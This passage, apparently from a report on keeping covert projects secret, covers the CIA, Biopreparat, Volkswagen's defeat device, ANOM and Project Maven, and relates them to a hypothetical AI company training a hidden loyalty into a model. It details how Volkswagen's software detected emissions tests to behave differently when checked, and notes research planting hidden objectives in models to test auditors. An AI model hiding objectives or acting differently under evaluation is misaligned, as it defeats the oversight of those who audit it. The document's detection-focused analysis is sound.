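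The CIA's own compartmentalization made it slow to see the danger. The office that managed the funding discovered the problem with the tax forms in December 1964 but apparently told the divisions running the projects little or nothing about it. A separate group that evaluated the projects did not understand the full risk either. An internal study did not conclude that every grant led to every other one until October 1966, Warner writes, and by then Wood had probably gone to *Ramparts*. Dividing a project so that nobody can see the whole may also leave nobody able to notice which financial records expose it.

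Eugene Groves, who had succeeded Sherburne as president, learned of the article on New Year's Day 1967. On February 13 a *New York Times* reporter saw the magazine's advertisement for it and called him. Groves confirmed the story, which the newspaper printed the next day, and the State Department then admitted that the CIA had paid the association since 1952. Within days Groves and his colleagues had named six other private groups that the CIA had supported. The association survived and gained members, but the international student body that the CIA had backed through the association collapsed in 1969.

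### MKUltra

MKUltra was a collection of research projects that the CIA ran from 1953 to 1964. It had no single cover story, because different participants saw different parts of it. A psychologist might receive a grant from a private foundation, and a hospital might receive a donation for a new building. The CIA wanted to learn how drugs, hypnosis and interrogation could influence people. Officials first feared that Communist governments had found a way to control prisoners' minds, and later wanted such methods for their own use.

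The US Senate's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) records a joint hearing on August 3, 1977, at which Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, told senators about 149 subprojects. The surviving papers named 185 researchers and assistants outside the government and 80 institutions. Turner listed 44 colleges or universities, 15 research foundations or companies, 12 hospitals or clinics and 3 prisons. These add up to only 74, and Senator Edward Kennedy spoke of 86 institutions, so none of the totals is exact. Six subprojects involved tests on people who did not know they were being tested. Another 19 probably used volunteers but may also have included unwitting subjects.

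Turner said most of the people and institutions involved did not know the CIA was the sponsor. John Gittinger, a psychologist who had worked for the agency for 26 years, described one of the fronts, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology. It paid for psychological, sociological and anthropological studies, including one of refugees from the failed Hungarian uprising of 1956. He guessed that it had about $150,000 a year. Like any foundation, it read researchers' reports and checked that they used their grants properly, but it left them free to publish. The CIA could learn from their work without telling them anything, and many never did anything for the agency except their own research.

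The CIA deceived one hospital more elaborately, giving $375,000 toward a new building at Georgetown University through an intermediary so that the money looked like a private donation. The government then matched it with public money, as it did for genuine gifts. In return for its contribution, the CIA expected to use one-sixth of the space and place up to three of its biochemists there under professional cover. Turner could not tell the senators what happened in the building afterward, because the papers covered only the plan.

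Some people inside the CIA also preferred not to know. Philip Goldman carried money to the man who ran a San Francisco apartment where, according to CIA documents, agents tested drugs on unsuspecting visitors. Goldman testified that he checked the receipts but neither knew nor tried to find out what the man was doing. Kennedy then showed him a 1963 memorandum, signed by Goldman, that discussed the experiments and their results. Goldman said he had only written down what he was told and no longer remembered it. Whether or not this was true, an official with such a job has a reason to avoid learning more, and the people running a scheme can benefit from that without having to lie to him.

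At least one researcher apparently found out. In 1955 a project on causing brain concussions got its money from the Office of Naval Research, but according to Senator Richard Schweiker's account of the files, the experimenter discovered that the navy was a cover for the CIA. He did not expose the cover. MKUltra then received a proposal for further work but never funded it.

MKUltra stayed secret for more than a decade after the CIA closed it in 1964, following a critical report by the agency's inspector general the year before. In January 1973 officials destroyed the program's files with the approval of the CIA's director, Richard Helms. The public learned the program's name in 1975, when investigators publicized the death of Frank Olson, an Army civilian who had fallen from a New York hotel window in 1953, about a week after the CIA gave him LSD without his knowledge. Two Senate committees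 could learn little more, because few records remained and the officials they questioned, including Sidney Gottlieb, who had run the program, said they could not remember the details.

An unusual filing decision then exposed details of MKUltra that CIA officials had not disclosed. The branch responsible for MKUltra normally kept the project's financial papers with its other files, where they would have been destroyed in 1973. But in 1970, for unknown reasons, its budget section had sent seven boxes of them to a records center outside Washington under its own name. People looking for MKUltra files therefore missed the boxes when they wanted to destroy the files and again when the Senate asked for them. In March 1977 Frank Laubinger, a CIA employee answering Freedom of Information Act requests, decided to check every list of the branch's stored papers, including the budget section's, and found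 the boxes. They held perhaps 8,000 pages.

Most of these pages were vouchers, accounts and approvals for payments. They contained little about the experiments' results, but they identified people and places, because the CIA could not pay a researcher without recording a payee. According to the inspector general, the CIA told its staff to write nothing down about the purpose of its drug tests, but a large organization is much harder to run without financial records. An AI company would also have to pay its contractors, and its invoices could lead an investigator to people who had worked on a suspicious dataset without knowing what it was for.

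Turner hesitated to notify the universities that had taken part unwittingly, because the news might damage their reputations more than remaining unaware would. Kennedy replied that they had a right to know and could not otherwise prevent it from happening again. Fourteen years after the inspector general's report, many of the researchers still did not know whether they had worked for the CIA.

### The Glomar Explorer

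In the early 1970s the CIA used a supposed deep-sea mining venture by the billionaire Howard Hughes as cover for an attempt to raise a Soviet submarine. Hughes's 618-foot ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, was said to be for collecting manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor. The submarine, the K-129, had sunk in the Pacific in March 1968 with 98 men and three nuclear missiles aboard, and lay more than three miles down. The CIA's *Project AZORIAN* recounts that in 1970 a team of engineers and contractors concluded that the only practical way to raise it was with a huge mechanical claw lowered from a ship.

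The CIA could not hide such a ship, so it needed a cover story. According to a May 1974 memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, quoted by Gizmodo, ocean mining suited the purpose because the industry was new and might be very profitable. Hardly anyone had built a mining ship for such depths, so other companies had no standard design to compare this one with. A mining ship would also need heavy lifting equipment and long periods over one spot, and the possible profits explained the cost. Hughes was known for secrecy and expensive projects, so a competitor who could not get answers from him had no cause to suspect the government.

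The cover story was so convincing that some people acted on it. The naval historian Norman Polmar told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that it encouraged further investigation of seabed mining. Real interest in the industry helped the CIA by making the false venture look more sensible, but it also drew attention to the ship. If others had started mining at those depths, they would have learned what a working mining ship looked like, and the *Explorer* might have become harder to explain.

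Hughes had agreed to provide the cover, and the contractors who designed the claw had to know what it would pick up. The people handling the recovery at sea also had to know. The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub* reports that they brought up the bodies of six Soviet sailors and buried them at sea. The CIA could keep shipyard competitors, mining companies and the public ignorant, but it could not deceive people who could see the submarine. Whether someone can be kept unaware depends partly on how close they come to the finished product.

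The secret lasted through the operation. The crews of Soviet vessels watched the ship at work in the summer of 1974 without understanding what it was doing, and in August it raised part of the submarine. That June, burglars had broken into a Los Angeles office of Hughes's company and stolen papers. CIA officials feared that these included a memo describing the project, although it is uncertain whether the burglars ever had it. To look for the memo, the CIA had to involve the FBI and the local police, and more people learned why it mattered. The *Los Angeles Times* printed an incomplete story in February 1975.

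William Colby, then the director of the CIA, persuaded several news organizations to hold back what they knew. On March 18 the columnist Jack Anderson revealed the project on the radio, and the next day *The New York Times* published a long article by Seymour Hersh. Aid's *Project Azorian* introduces White House records of how President Ford and his cabinet discussed the leaks. Although the burglars had exposed nothing directly, officials did the damage themselves by telling policemen, and later editors, about the secret so that they would help protect it.

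The United States gave up its plan to return for the rest of the wreck. The cover had lasted about five years, counting from the decision to use a claw, and it had achieved its main purpose even though it was eventually exposed. The salvage crew needed to work undisturbed for one summer, and the CIA could tolerate exposure some months later much better than exposure before the ship sailed.

### Biopreparat

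In 1973, a year after signing the treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a network of civilian research institutes and factories. Its laboratories did research on biological weapons for the Ministry of Defense, including genetically engineered bacteria and viruses. Their official purpose was to develop vaccines and new ways of protecting crops. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, calls the Soviet program by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

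Vladimir Pasechnik began as an unwitting contributor. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), the defense ministry offered him his own biotechnology laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited equipment budget and permission to recruit 400 of the best scientists, supposedly so that Soviet basic research in microbiology could compete with the West. He understood the real purpose only after he had hired the staff and built up the institute, when he was directed to develop equipment and production methods for weapons. It was the sort of laboratory a good scientist would want, and leaving would have meant abandoning his work and confronting the government that had paid for it.

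People who learned about the weapons received a different explanation. Raymond Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had been required to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the KGB told them the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. But President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, and journalists had watched the Army destroy its stocks. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them.

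The vaccine story hid what the laboratories were making. The KGB's false claim about America was a second cover story, which gave the people who already knew a reason to continue. An outsider could have disproved the vaccine story by inspecting the equipment, but a scientist could have disproved the claim about America only with information from abroad, which the same government controlled. A manager in an AI company might likewise tell his engineers that a hidden loyalty exists to protect the model from hostile competitors. An engineer who believed this would know about the loyalty but could still be deceived about why anyone wanted it.

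Even the managers of Biopreparat did not know everything. Communist Party leaders and the military general staff decided how the weapons might be used, and nobody in the civilian network had a high enough clearance to take part. Some scientists still learned about the military side from officers who talked at work or while relaxing. Groves had faced the same problem at Los Alamos.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, did the most to persuade the Soviet leadership, arguing around 1970 that genetic engineering would be vital for weapons. Several scientists told Zilinskas and his colleague that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and wanted money and influence for Soviet biology. He supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. If these accounts are right, he promoted weapons to win support for the same field that military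 officials were using as cover.

An accident nearly exposed the program in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The outbreak was strong evidence that something was wrong, but Western experts argued about the cause for years because the government's explanation was an ordinary one and foreigners could not examine the laboratory or the victims' records.

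Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, about fifteen years after accepting the laboratory. By then he directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to slides from a University of Maryland (2013) book presentation. British and American intelligence services learned from him that the effort was ten times larger than they had estimated, the Federation of American Scientists writes. Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat manager, defected in 1992 and gave further details. That year Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet program had violated the treaty and ordered it to stop. Later Russian officials again claimed it had been purely defensive.

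### How the four secrets came out

No unwitting contributor in the four cases worked out the purpose alone and then exposed it. The naval researcher who discovered that the CIA was behind his grant kept quiet, as far as the files show. The students who read the annual reports were outsiders, and few people believed them. The Manhattan Project's unwitting workers had not revealed its purpose either.

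Yet two of the people who did the most damage had started out unwitting. Wood and Pasechnik both accepted a job under a false description and learned the truth later, Wood from his own president and Pasechnik from the work itself. A person recruited this way has had no chance to refuse, and has the same motive to talk as a rater who finds out that her cover story was false. Wood went to the press about six months after his lunch with Sherburne. Pasechnik waited much longer, but he had to leave the country to speak safely. In the witness formula given earlier, these men would move from the group with probability *q* to the group with probability *p*, and their *p* may be higher than that of people who knew from the beginning. Anyone planning a scheme that lasts for years has to expect some unwitting employees to learn the truth, because they get promoted, take on new duties and talk to informed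 colleagues.

People who had known from the beginning often kept the secret. Most of the Student Association officers who knew about the arrangement said nothing for fifteen years, and several defended it afterward. The senior officials of MKUltra revealed almost nothing even when senators questioned them. Loyalty in a conflict with the Soviet Union and the threat of prison gave them reasons to stay silent that an AI engineer might lack. But they also had a reason to stay silent because they shared responsibility for what they had done, and so would an engineer who had knowingly trained a secret loyalty into a model.

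Records exposed most of the researchers and institutions in MKUltra without any informed person's help, and they gave newspapers proof of Wood's story about the Student Association. The tax forms were useful even though the people who had filed them did not know what they revealed. This is encouraging for someone trying to detect such a scheme, because records can expose it even if everyone who knows about it stays loyal. However, the CIA's boxes survived by mistake and were not found until thirteen years after the program had ended.

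Chance played a part in almost every case, but its effects depended on whether people could investigate afterward. The burglary in Los Angeles became a newspaper story because American reporters could question officials and publish the answers. The much deadlier accident in Sverdlovsk did not produce proof because the Soviet government controlled the site. An AI company could keep reporters out of its offices, but it could not stop customers from examining its model's answers or a court from demanding the company's files.

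### Secrets that stayed secret

All four cases are flawed as evidence because they became public. Historians can't study a front organization that nobody has identified. This is a selection problem, because how cases enter the sample is connected to what the researcher wants to measure.

Books about the projects that became known can show how exposure happens, but not how likely it is, because they leave out the projects that stayed secret. If governments ran five projects of this kind and four became known, secrecy would look nearly hopeless. If they ran four hundred and the same four became known, secrecy would have succeeded 99 percent of the time, yet the books about those four would be identical. The known cases do prove that a secret of this kind can last fifteen years or more while hundreds of people unwittingly contribute to the project.

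The same problem distorts estimates of how long secrets last. Nobody can count the secret projects that are still hidden, so an average based on exposed projects leaves out the longest-lived secrets and will usually be too short.

How a secret came out also affects what people know about it. The surviving MKUltra records are mostly vouchers, so historians know much more about who received money than about what the experiments did. All of the Biopreparat documents from the time remain classified, Zilinskas writes, and the officers who ran the military side have not spoken about it except to deny it. Most of what outsiders know comes from civilian scientists who defected or later agreed to talk, which may make the program seem more dependent on such people than it was. The CIA's history of the Student Association is heavily redacted, and the agency has never revealed exactly what it recovered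 from the submarine. When reporters asked for its records on the ship, the agency tried to keep the secret deep, in Scheppele's terms, by refusing to say whether any existed. American lawyers still call such a refusal a Glomar response.

A few sets of secrets come closer to a fair sample because they surfaced together. Laubinger's boxes contained records of 149 subprojects, most of which nobody had exposed separately. The people who worked on them generally had not discovered the sponsor, and in August 1977 the press had still not named many of the 80 institutions. The six groups that Groves and his colleagues named in 1967 are similar, though rumors had already reached some of them. In both cases the individual parts stayed well hidden until someone found a link to their common sponsor. This suggests that keeping contributors unaware protected each part quite effectively and that the shared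 funding was the greater weakness. But even these sets came to light only because one record survived or one person talked, and nobody knows how many others remain hidden because no record survived and no one talked.

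## Hidden purposes in software and computer systems, 2006–2021

Groves needed thousands of operators at Oak Ridge because every additional gram of enriched uranium took more work. Most of the work on a hidden software function is done once, and a company can then copy it into half a million products without more people having to know about it. But each copy is also evidence that a stranger can test or take apart years later. Volkswagen was caught this way with its diesel cars, and the FBI very nearly was with a phone company it secretly ran. Computers also changed secrecy inside organizations, because files from many compartments sat on the same machines, and somebody had to maintain those machines.

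### Volkswagen's "acoustic function"

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel engine for the American market realized that it could not both meet strict new US limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. They used software that recognized official emissions tests and kept the exhaust within the limits during them. On the road the software reduced the exhaust treatment, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times what the standard allowed. American regulators call such a mechanism a "defeat device." The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, signed in January 2017, includes a statement of facts that the company accepted as true. According to that statement, about 585,000 cars with such software, including Audis and Porsches, were sold in the United States from 2009 through 2015.

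Emissions tests are easy to recognize because they are standardized. A laboratory puts the car on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles, so anyone with the schedule can work out how far a car under test should have traveled at any moment. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, took apart the code of the engine computer and found that it relied on this. For each test profile *i*, the code held a lower and an upper curve of distance against time. It kept the car in its clean mode as long as the distance traveled, *d*(*t*), had stayed between the curves of at least one profile since the start:

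lower*ᵢ*(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ upper*ᵢ*(*t*)

Once a car had strayed outside every pair of curves, it had to be on the road, so the code switched to the dirtier settings. Mistaking a normal drive for a test did not harm the scheme, because it only made the car run cleaner for a while. Later versions held ten profiles, and for three of them the code also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees, because testers don't steer a car on rollers.

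The engineers called this the acoustic function, a name that may originally have been accurate. Green Car Reports, citing the German business publication *Handelsblatt*, reported that Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi had developed the software in 1999 while trying to make diesel engines quieter, and had apparently never put it into production cars. If so, nobody at Volkswagen had to invent a cover story, because the engineers took the name from Audi along with the idea and kept it for a function that now served to pass tests.

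Bosch, which supplied Volkswagen's engine computers, used a similar name in its technical documents, where it called the test detector a "customer-specific acoustic condition." One of these documents, from 2009, runs to 8,771 pages, and the diagram of the acoustic condition is on page 3,102. A reader looking for another function would have had no reason to study the diagram, though one who did might have wondered why a noise setting depended on how far the car had driven.

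Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code. Bosch wrote it and left certain values, including the curves, for each carmaker to set for its own models. A programmer could therefore have written the comparison without knowing which tests the curves would match. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created the defeat device, but it is unknown whether anyone at Bosch worked on it without that knowledge, because a programmer's understanding can't be determined from the code.

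### Who knew at Volkswagen

People who worked closely with the function understood its real purpose despite the label. On May 17, 2006, an engineer wrote to colleagues in engine development that the acoustic function was active nearly all the time in their current settings. He called it "pure" cycle-beating, meaning a way to cheat the test, and warned that they absolutely could not use it like that in the American project. That autumn other engineers also objected and, with their supervisors' support, took the matter to the head of the department. The department head decided at a meeting in November to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

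The argument came up again in October 2007, and then in 2012, when exhaust parts were failing in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the parts than they could withstand for long. To explain this to two senior supervisors, one of whom had joined Volkswagen only the year before, the engineers had to explain the software. Both supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used. When a hidden function goes wrong, the people who repair it have to learn what it does.

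Some engineers objected to the proposed fix, which added the steering wheel check so that the software would recognize tests more reliably. The newer of the two supervisors approved it in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new version in new cars and later in old ones during maintenance, telling customers and regulators that the update would improve the vehicles. A mechanic could install it without knowing its real purpose.

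The statement of facts does not give the number of people who knew about the device. It identifies six supervisors by letter and refers to other employees at Volkswagen, Audi and a Berlin engineering firm half-owned by Volkswagen. One of the six oversaw about 10,000 people. About 40 employees later deleted documents, though some may have learned of the device only in its last weeks. A reasonable guess is that several dozen people knew, while many thousands in the organization did not.

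What the people who worked near the function knew is less certain. According to the statement, the employees who misled regulators knew the truth, but it does not specify whether everyone in the Michigan office that prepared the applications or the California center that tested the cars did. It also defines "supervisors" as employees below the management board, which leaves open what the board knew. Prosecutors and the company agreed on this account, but the individuals it describes did not have to accept it. Prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives separately that January, according to the Department of Justice.

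As far as the statement shows, none of the engineers who objected between 2006 and 2013 told a regulator. They raised their doubts with the managers who could overrule them, much as Franck and Szilard had raised theirs with the government.

### How the road tests exposed it

In March 2014 some Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured the exhaust of three cars on the road. Two were affected Volkswagen diesels, which had emitted up to about 40 times the nitrogen oxides that the official test allowed. The researchers could detect this just by driving the cars in a way that the software did not recognize as a test, without an informant or access to the code.

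Their result showed that something was wrong but not that anyone intended it. Volkswagen used this uncertainty for 17 months. Its engineers formed a task force to answer questions from the California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator. Supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the device. In October 2014 employees told the board that driving patterns and technical faults explained the difference, and they offered repairs. The regulators ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions.

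The regulators could also do something the university researchers could not: withhold the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models, which they threatened to do. On August 18, 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would keep the device hidden at a meeting in California the next day. An employee ignored the script and said at the meeting that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the device on September 3, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the case public on September 18.

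An informed employee helped to end the secret, but only after outsiders had measured its effects and regulators had spent more than a year asking about them. Each false explanation also gave the regulators something new to check. The employee may have decided that the truth would come out anyway, although the statement gives no motive.

Between those meetings, employees deleted thousands of documents after several of them took a company lawyer's remarks as a suggestion to do so. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. Nobody could delete the software itself, which was in hundreds of thousands of cars and on the company's own website for repair shops. Contag and colleagues gathered 926 versions of the engine code, mostly from that site and from enthusiasts who modify their cars, and wrote a program that searched for the test-detecting curves. It found potential defeat devices in 406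 of them, across eight years of releases. The researchers also described a different device in a Fiat, which relied on a timer. They believe nobody had publicly identified it before.

The search was quick because the researchers already knew what the Volkswagen pattern looked like. UC San Diego, where several of them worked, calls the acoustic label a euphemism, and a search for the word "cheat" would have found nothing. According to WardsAuto's *Reports Suggest Audi Used Four Defeat Devices in V-6 Diesel*, Audi had another suspected device that it called an "engine warm-up function." German authorities suspected that up to 200,000 vehicles in Germany used that function. Audi reportedly kept installing such devices until early 2018, more than two years after the EPA's announcement.

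Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion for car owners and for reducing pollution.

### ANOM

In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. A developer who had sold similar phones was preparing a replacement called ANOM and offered it to the FBI through a lawyer, hoping for lenient treatment. The FBI accepted, paid the developer about $120,000 plus $60,000 for travel, and paid for the phones and servers. It secretly ran ANOM for roughly three years, selling phones to customers who wanted to hide their communications from the police.

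The app gave each user a contact called "bot" that did not appear in their contact list. Whenever the user sent a message, the app also sent a copy to this contact, along with the phone's location. The messages were encrypted, as the sellers promised, but the police received copies. Cox published parts of the code in *This Is the Code the FBI Used to Wiretap the World* and reported that most of the people who worked on the app did not know it served the police.

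Cox spoke to some of the programmers for a book about the operation and described their situation on Rhysider's podcast, *Darknet Diaries*. They were ordinary freelancers, and one had found the job online. The developer told them that ANOM sold its app to companies that needed copies of their employees' messages for legal reasons. Banks do keep such archives, and US Customs and Border Protection uses a version of the encrypted app Wickr that can create them. A programmer who checked the story would have found real products like the one he thought he was building.

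The story also explained the app's most suspicious feature, the copying of messages. Programmers could openly discuss, write and test it because they thought the customer had asked for it. Their false belief barely hindered the work, because an archive for a bank needs nearly the same code as one for the FBI. A cover story interferes least when the stated purpose and the real one call for the same work, which would not be true of the imaginary neutrality project.

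The developer kept three groups apart. One designed the app, another adapted the phone's operating system, and a third sold the phones to criminals. Cox said the groups never really communicated, but he was still surprised that nothing leaked. If the app designers had talked to the sellers, they would have learned that the customers were criminals, not banks.

Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the use of ordinary programmers "bonkers." He compared it to an arms manufacturer hiring a fireworks company to make missile parts without telling it what they were. He would have expected the FBI to use its own engineers with security clearances. Part of the reason it did not is that the FBI had not hired the programmers. Australian police told The New Daily (2021) that the developers had worked on the app for a considerable time before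 law enforcement joined, just before its release. The developers therefore already had an ordinary explanation for their work when the police took over the project.

The sellers knew that they were supplying criminals and advertised the phones as "designed by criminals for criminals," according to the Department of Justice's *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, but they wrongly believed that the company was on the same side. This belief made them good salesmen, and some criminals liked the phones so much that they tried to buy the company and began calling themselves its chief executive. The sellers also had their own reasons to avoid attention. 404 Media reports that when Google phones suitable for ANOM ran short, the FBI flew duffel bags full of phones to Europe, and Dutch police left them at a hiding place for the sellers to collect.

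Running the front well enough to attract customers was a large job. Andrew Young, who led the prosecution until August 2020, told Motherboard that the FBI had to "run a good company" as well as a good investigation, including customer service and technical support. The FBI also had to avoid revealing what it learned. Officers who acted on the messages sometimes wrote up the intelligence as if it had come from an informant. This kept ANOM out of the paperwork but also hid the source of the evidence from people in the justice system, who had a claim to know it.

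An outsider nearly exposed the operation in March 2021. *FBI paid renegade developer $180k for backdoored AN0M chat app* (2021) reports that a blog post explained how the code worked but blamed the app's makers for the back door. The post later disappeared. Its writer had found the hidden function by examining the product, as Contag and colleagues did with Volkswagen's code, but could not tell from the code who was reading the messages.

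The FBI itself ended the secrecy on June 7, 2021. By then criminals had bought more than 12,000 devices, more than 300 criminal groups in over 100 countries had used them, and the FBI had collected 27 million messages. Police had made 800 arrests, more than 500 of them in the last two days, and had seized over 8 tons of cocaine, 250 firearms and $48 million. The FBI credited the messages with helping to avert more than 150 threats to life. By 2022 the number of arrests had passed 1,000. Prosecutors charged 17 alleged distributors, and the Department of Justice's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty* reports that all eight extradited by then had admitted to racketeering conspiracy.

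ANOM is known because its owners announced it, not because the secret leaked, so it is better evidence than most that uninformed developers and sellers can work for years without discovering the purpose. But it is only one case, and the FBI might have said much less about an operation that had gone badly. The announcement also helped the police, who wanted criminals to stop trusting encrypted phones. The acting US attorney in San Diego said the aim was to "shatter any confidence" in the industry that sold them.

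### Snowden and the administrator's view

Edward Snowden was a contractor in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In a 2016 audit of the agency, the Department of Defense Inspector General wrote that Snowden took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing stories based on the documents, which revealed that the NSA was gathering millions of Americans' phone records and intercepting some internet traffic, including through a program called PRISM. Researchers have since used PRISM in a formula for leak risk.

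The NSA followed need-to-know rules, but on a computer system a compartment is mainly a list of permissions that someone has to maintain. Systems administrators create accounts, set permissions, make backups and move files when a machine fails. They need what the NSA calls privileged access, which is greater than an ordinary user's. The access that lets them repair the system also lets them get around its restrictions, so they may be able to open or copy files they have no reason to read.

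This reverses the arrangement at Oak Ridge, where the lowest-ranking workers saw the least. Snowden ranked fairly low at the NSA, but his technical role gave him access to many compartments. The infrastructure engineer in the opening example, who could see that a secret dataset existed but could not open it, is a milder case. Someone at her company must be able to change the permissions on that dataset, and that person may be a technician whom neither executive thought to inform.

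General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a congressional committee in June 2013 that the agency had at least 1,000 systems administrators, a growing number of them contractors. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) reports his diagnosis that too many people had access. If each administrator were as likely to expose a secret as a rater in the earlier example, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 would raise the chance that none of them exposed it from about 37 percent to about 90 percent. An administrator is also a more dangerous witness than a rater because he can take documents that prove his claims.

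In July 2013, Alexander announced a "two-man rule" under which an administrator could read or move key information only with another administrator present. He said in CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA* that the rule would take time to spread because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix and some small ones had only one administrator. Fox News reported that Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, said the government would also stop storing so much information in one place. Alexander also planned to cut the number of administrators by 90 percent. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier thought that limiting the number of trusted people was the best defense, but he called the planned cut late and warned that two-person control can double personnel costs.

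The audit three years later found much less progress than the NSA had reported. The agency had drawn up 40 measures after the leak and told Congress in June 2015 that 34 were complete. The auditors examined seven that concerned privileged access and judged two effective and two partly in place. One of the partial measures was two-person access to data centers, where the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The other three measures had not worked. The NSA had not fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users, and it had not reduced the number of those users or the number of people allowed to copy data onto portable devices.

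One reason was that the NSA had never known how many people had privileged access or were allowed to copy data. It had tracked privileged users on a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce, and its list of people allowed to copy data had become corrupted in the months before the leak. After the leak, it withdrew many users' privileges and made them reapply. It then treated the lower total as a reduction, but the number rose steadily afterward. The NSA replied that it had acted in haste because the danger was urgent, and that no single measure could remove the threat from insiders.

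In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee also concluded that the agency had not done enough to prevent another large leak. The Century Foundation published a rebuttal that called the committee's summary one-sided and contemptuous of fact. It objected to the committee's treatment of Snowden and his disclosures as a whole. The auditors, who had visited the sites, had reached a view of the access controls similar to the committee's.

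Such controls also protect secrets that should be exposed. Requiring two administrators to be present to open a file stops a lone employee from stealing it, but it also stops one who suspects wrongdoing from reading it. The rule helps an investigator more when it also covers changes, because then anyone who wants to alter a system secretly needs a second person.

### Behavior and access

At Volkswagen, the people closest to the "acoustic function" understood what it did, and the label lasted because they went along with it. ANOM's programmers could openly discuss copying messages because they believed the explanation they had been given. In both projects, a neutral description was enough to get the work done. Outsiders still found the hidden functions because they had the product itself and did not depend on the description.

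Someone who tests a product can learn what it does, but usually needs other evidence to establish who wanted it to do that and why. The road tests showed how much the cars polluted, but Volkswagen could still blame technical faults. The blogger who understood ANOM's code accused the wrong people. An administrator can find evidence of purpose in internal records. Snowden could copy documents in which the NSA described its own programs, so he did not have to infer their purpose from their effects.

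Customers can question a chatbot as freely as the West Virginia researchers could drive a car, but they have no equivalent of the legal limit on nitrogen oxides to test it against. An answer that is slightly too kind to a chief executive breaks no measurable rule, unlike a car that emits 40 times the limit, and a company could blame it on poor training data for much longer than 17 months. Researchers have since deliberately trained hidden objectives into AI models to see what auditors can find. If the evidence from outside is weak, detecting a hidden objective depends more on the people who administer the company's systems and can see which data went into the model and who put them there.

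## AI workers who were not told what their work was for, 2017–2026

People who prepare data for AI systems often don't know which company will use it or what the finished system will do, usually for ordinary business reasons. Clients hide their names to protect trade secrets, and labeling firms pass on only the instructions a task requires. An executive who wanted unwitting contributors for a covert project could therefore hire people who are already used to not knowing what their work is for.

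### Project Maven's labelers

Project Maven was a US Defense Department program that used AI to sort through drone video faster than human analysts could. Google joined in 2017. Before its software could learn to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart, people had to label them in a set of images. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that Google sent the images that October to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, a company that split large jobs into tiny tasks and offered them to people online. Google's engineers improved the instructions as the work went on, and the labeling began to show results within about a month.

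Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said customers could choose to show their names, but most stayed anonymous. Sites like Figure Eight paid as little as $1 an hour. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, so a Russian may well have helped train a Pentagon program without knowing it.

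Figure Eight does not seem to have lied to anyone. A former worker said that people were usually given a reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognize it, but not the name of the company that would get the data. Such a reason is true but incomplete, so a suspicious worker who checks it finds nothing wrong. Not knowing the customer probably didn't make the labels worse, because a box around a building is the same whether the customer makes maps or analyzes drone video. ANOM's programmers, who worked on a supposed archive for banks, were in a similar position.

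More than 3,000 of Google's own employees signed a petition against Maven after finding out about it in 2018, and about a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Google answered that the contract was only a test, covered unclassified images and was for "non-offensive uses only." Executives told staff that it was worth just $9 million, although internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. After the protests, Google decided not to renew the contract.

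The labelers do not seem to have protested. Pleskow said in September 2018 that he knew of no discontent among them. He had a commercial reason to say so, but he may have been right, because a worker who had drawn boxes around buildings the previous autumn could not tell that the work was for Maven. The labelers' part in the project did not become public until February 2019, more than a year after they had started. They also had no office where they could circulate a petition. Everyone at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making from the government's announcement in August 1945, but many of the Maven labelers may still not know what their work was for.

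### Google's secret search engine for China

While the crowd workers were labeling images, another group at Google was building a search engine for China, called Dragonfly. It would have blocked information about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest to satisfy Chinese censors, and linked people's searches to their phone numbers. The engineers knew about the censorship, but Google hid the project from almost everyone else in the company, including some of the people who should have reviewed it.

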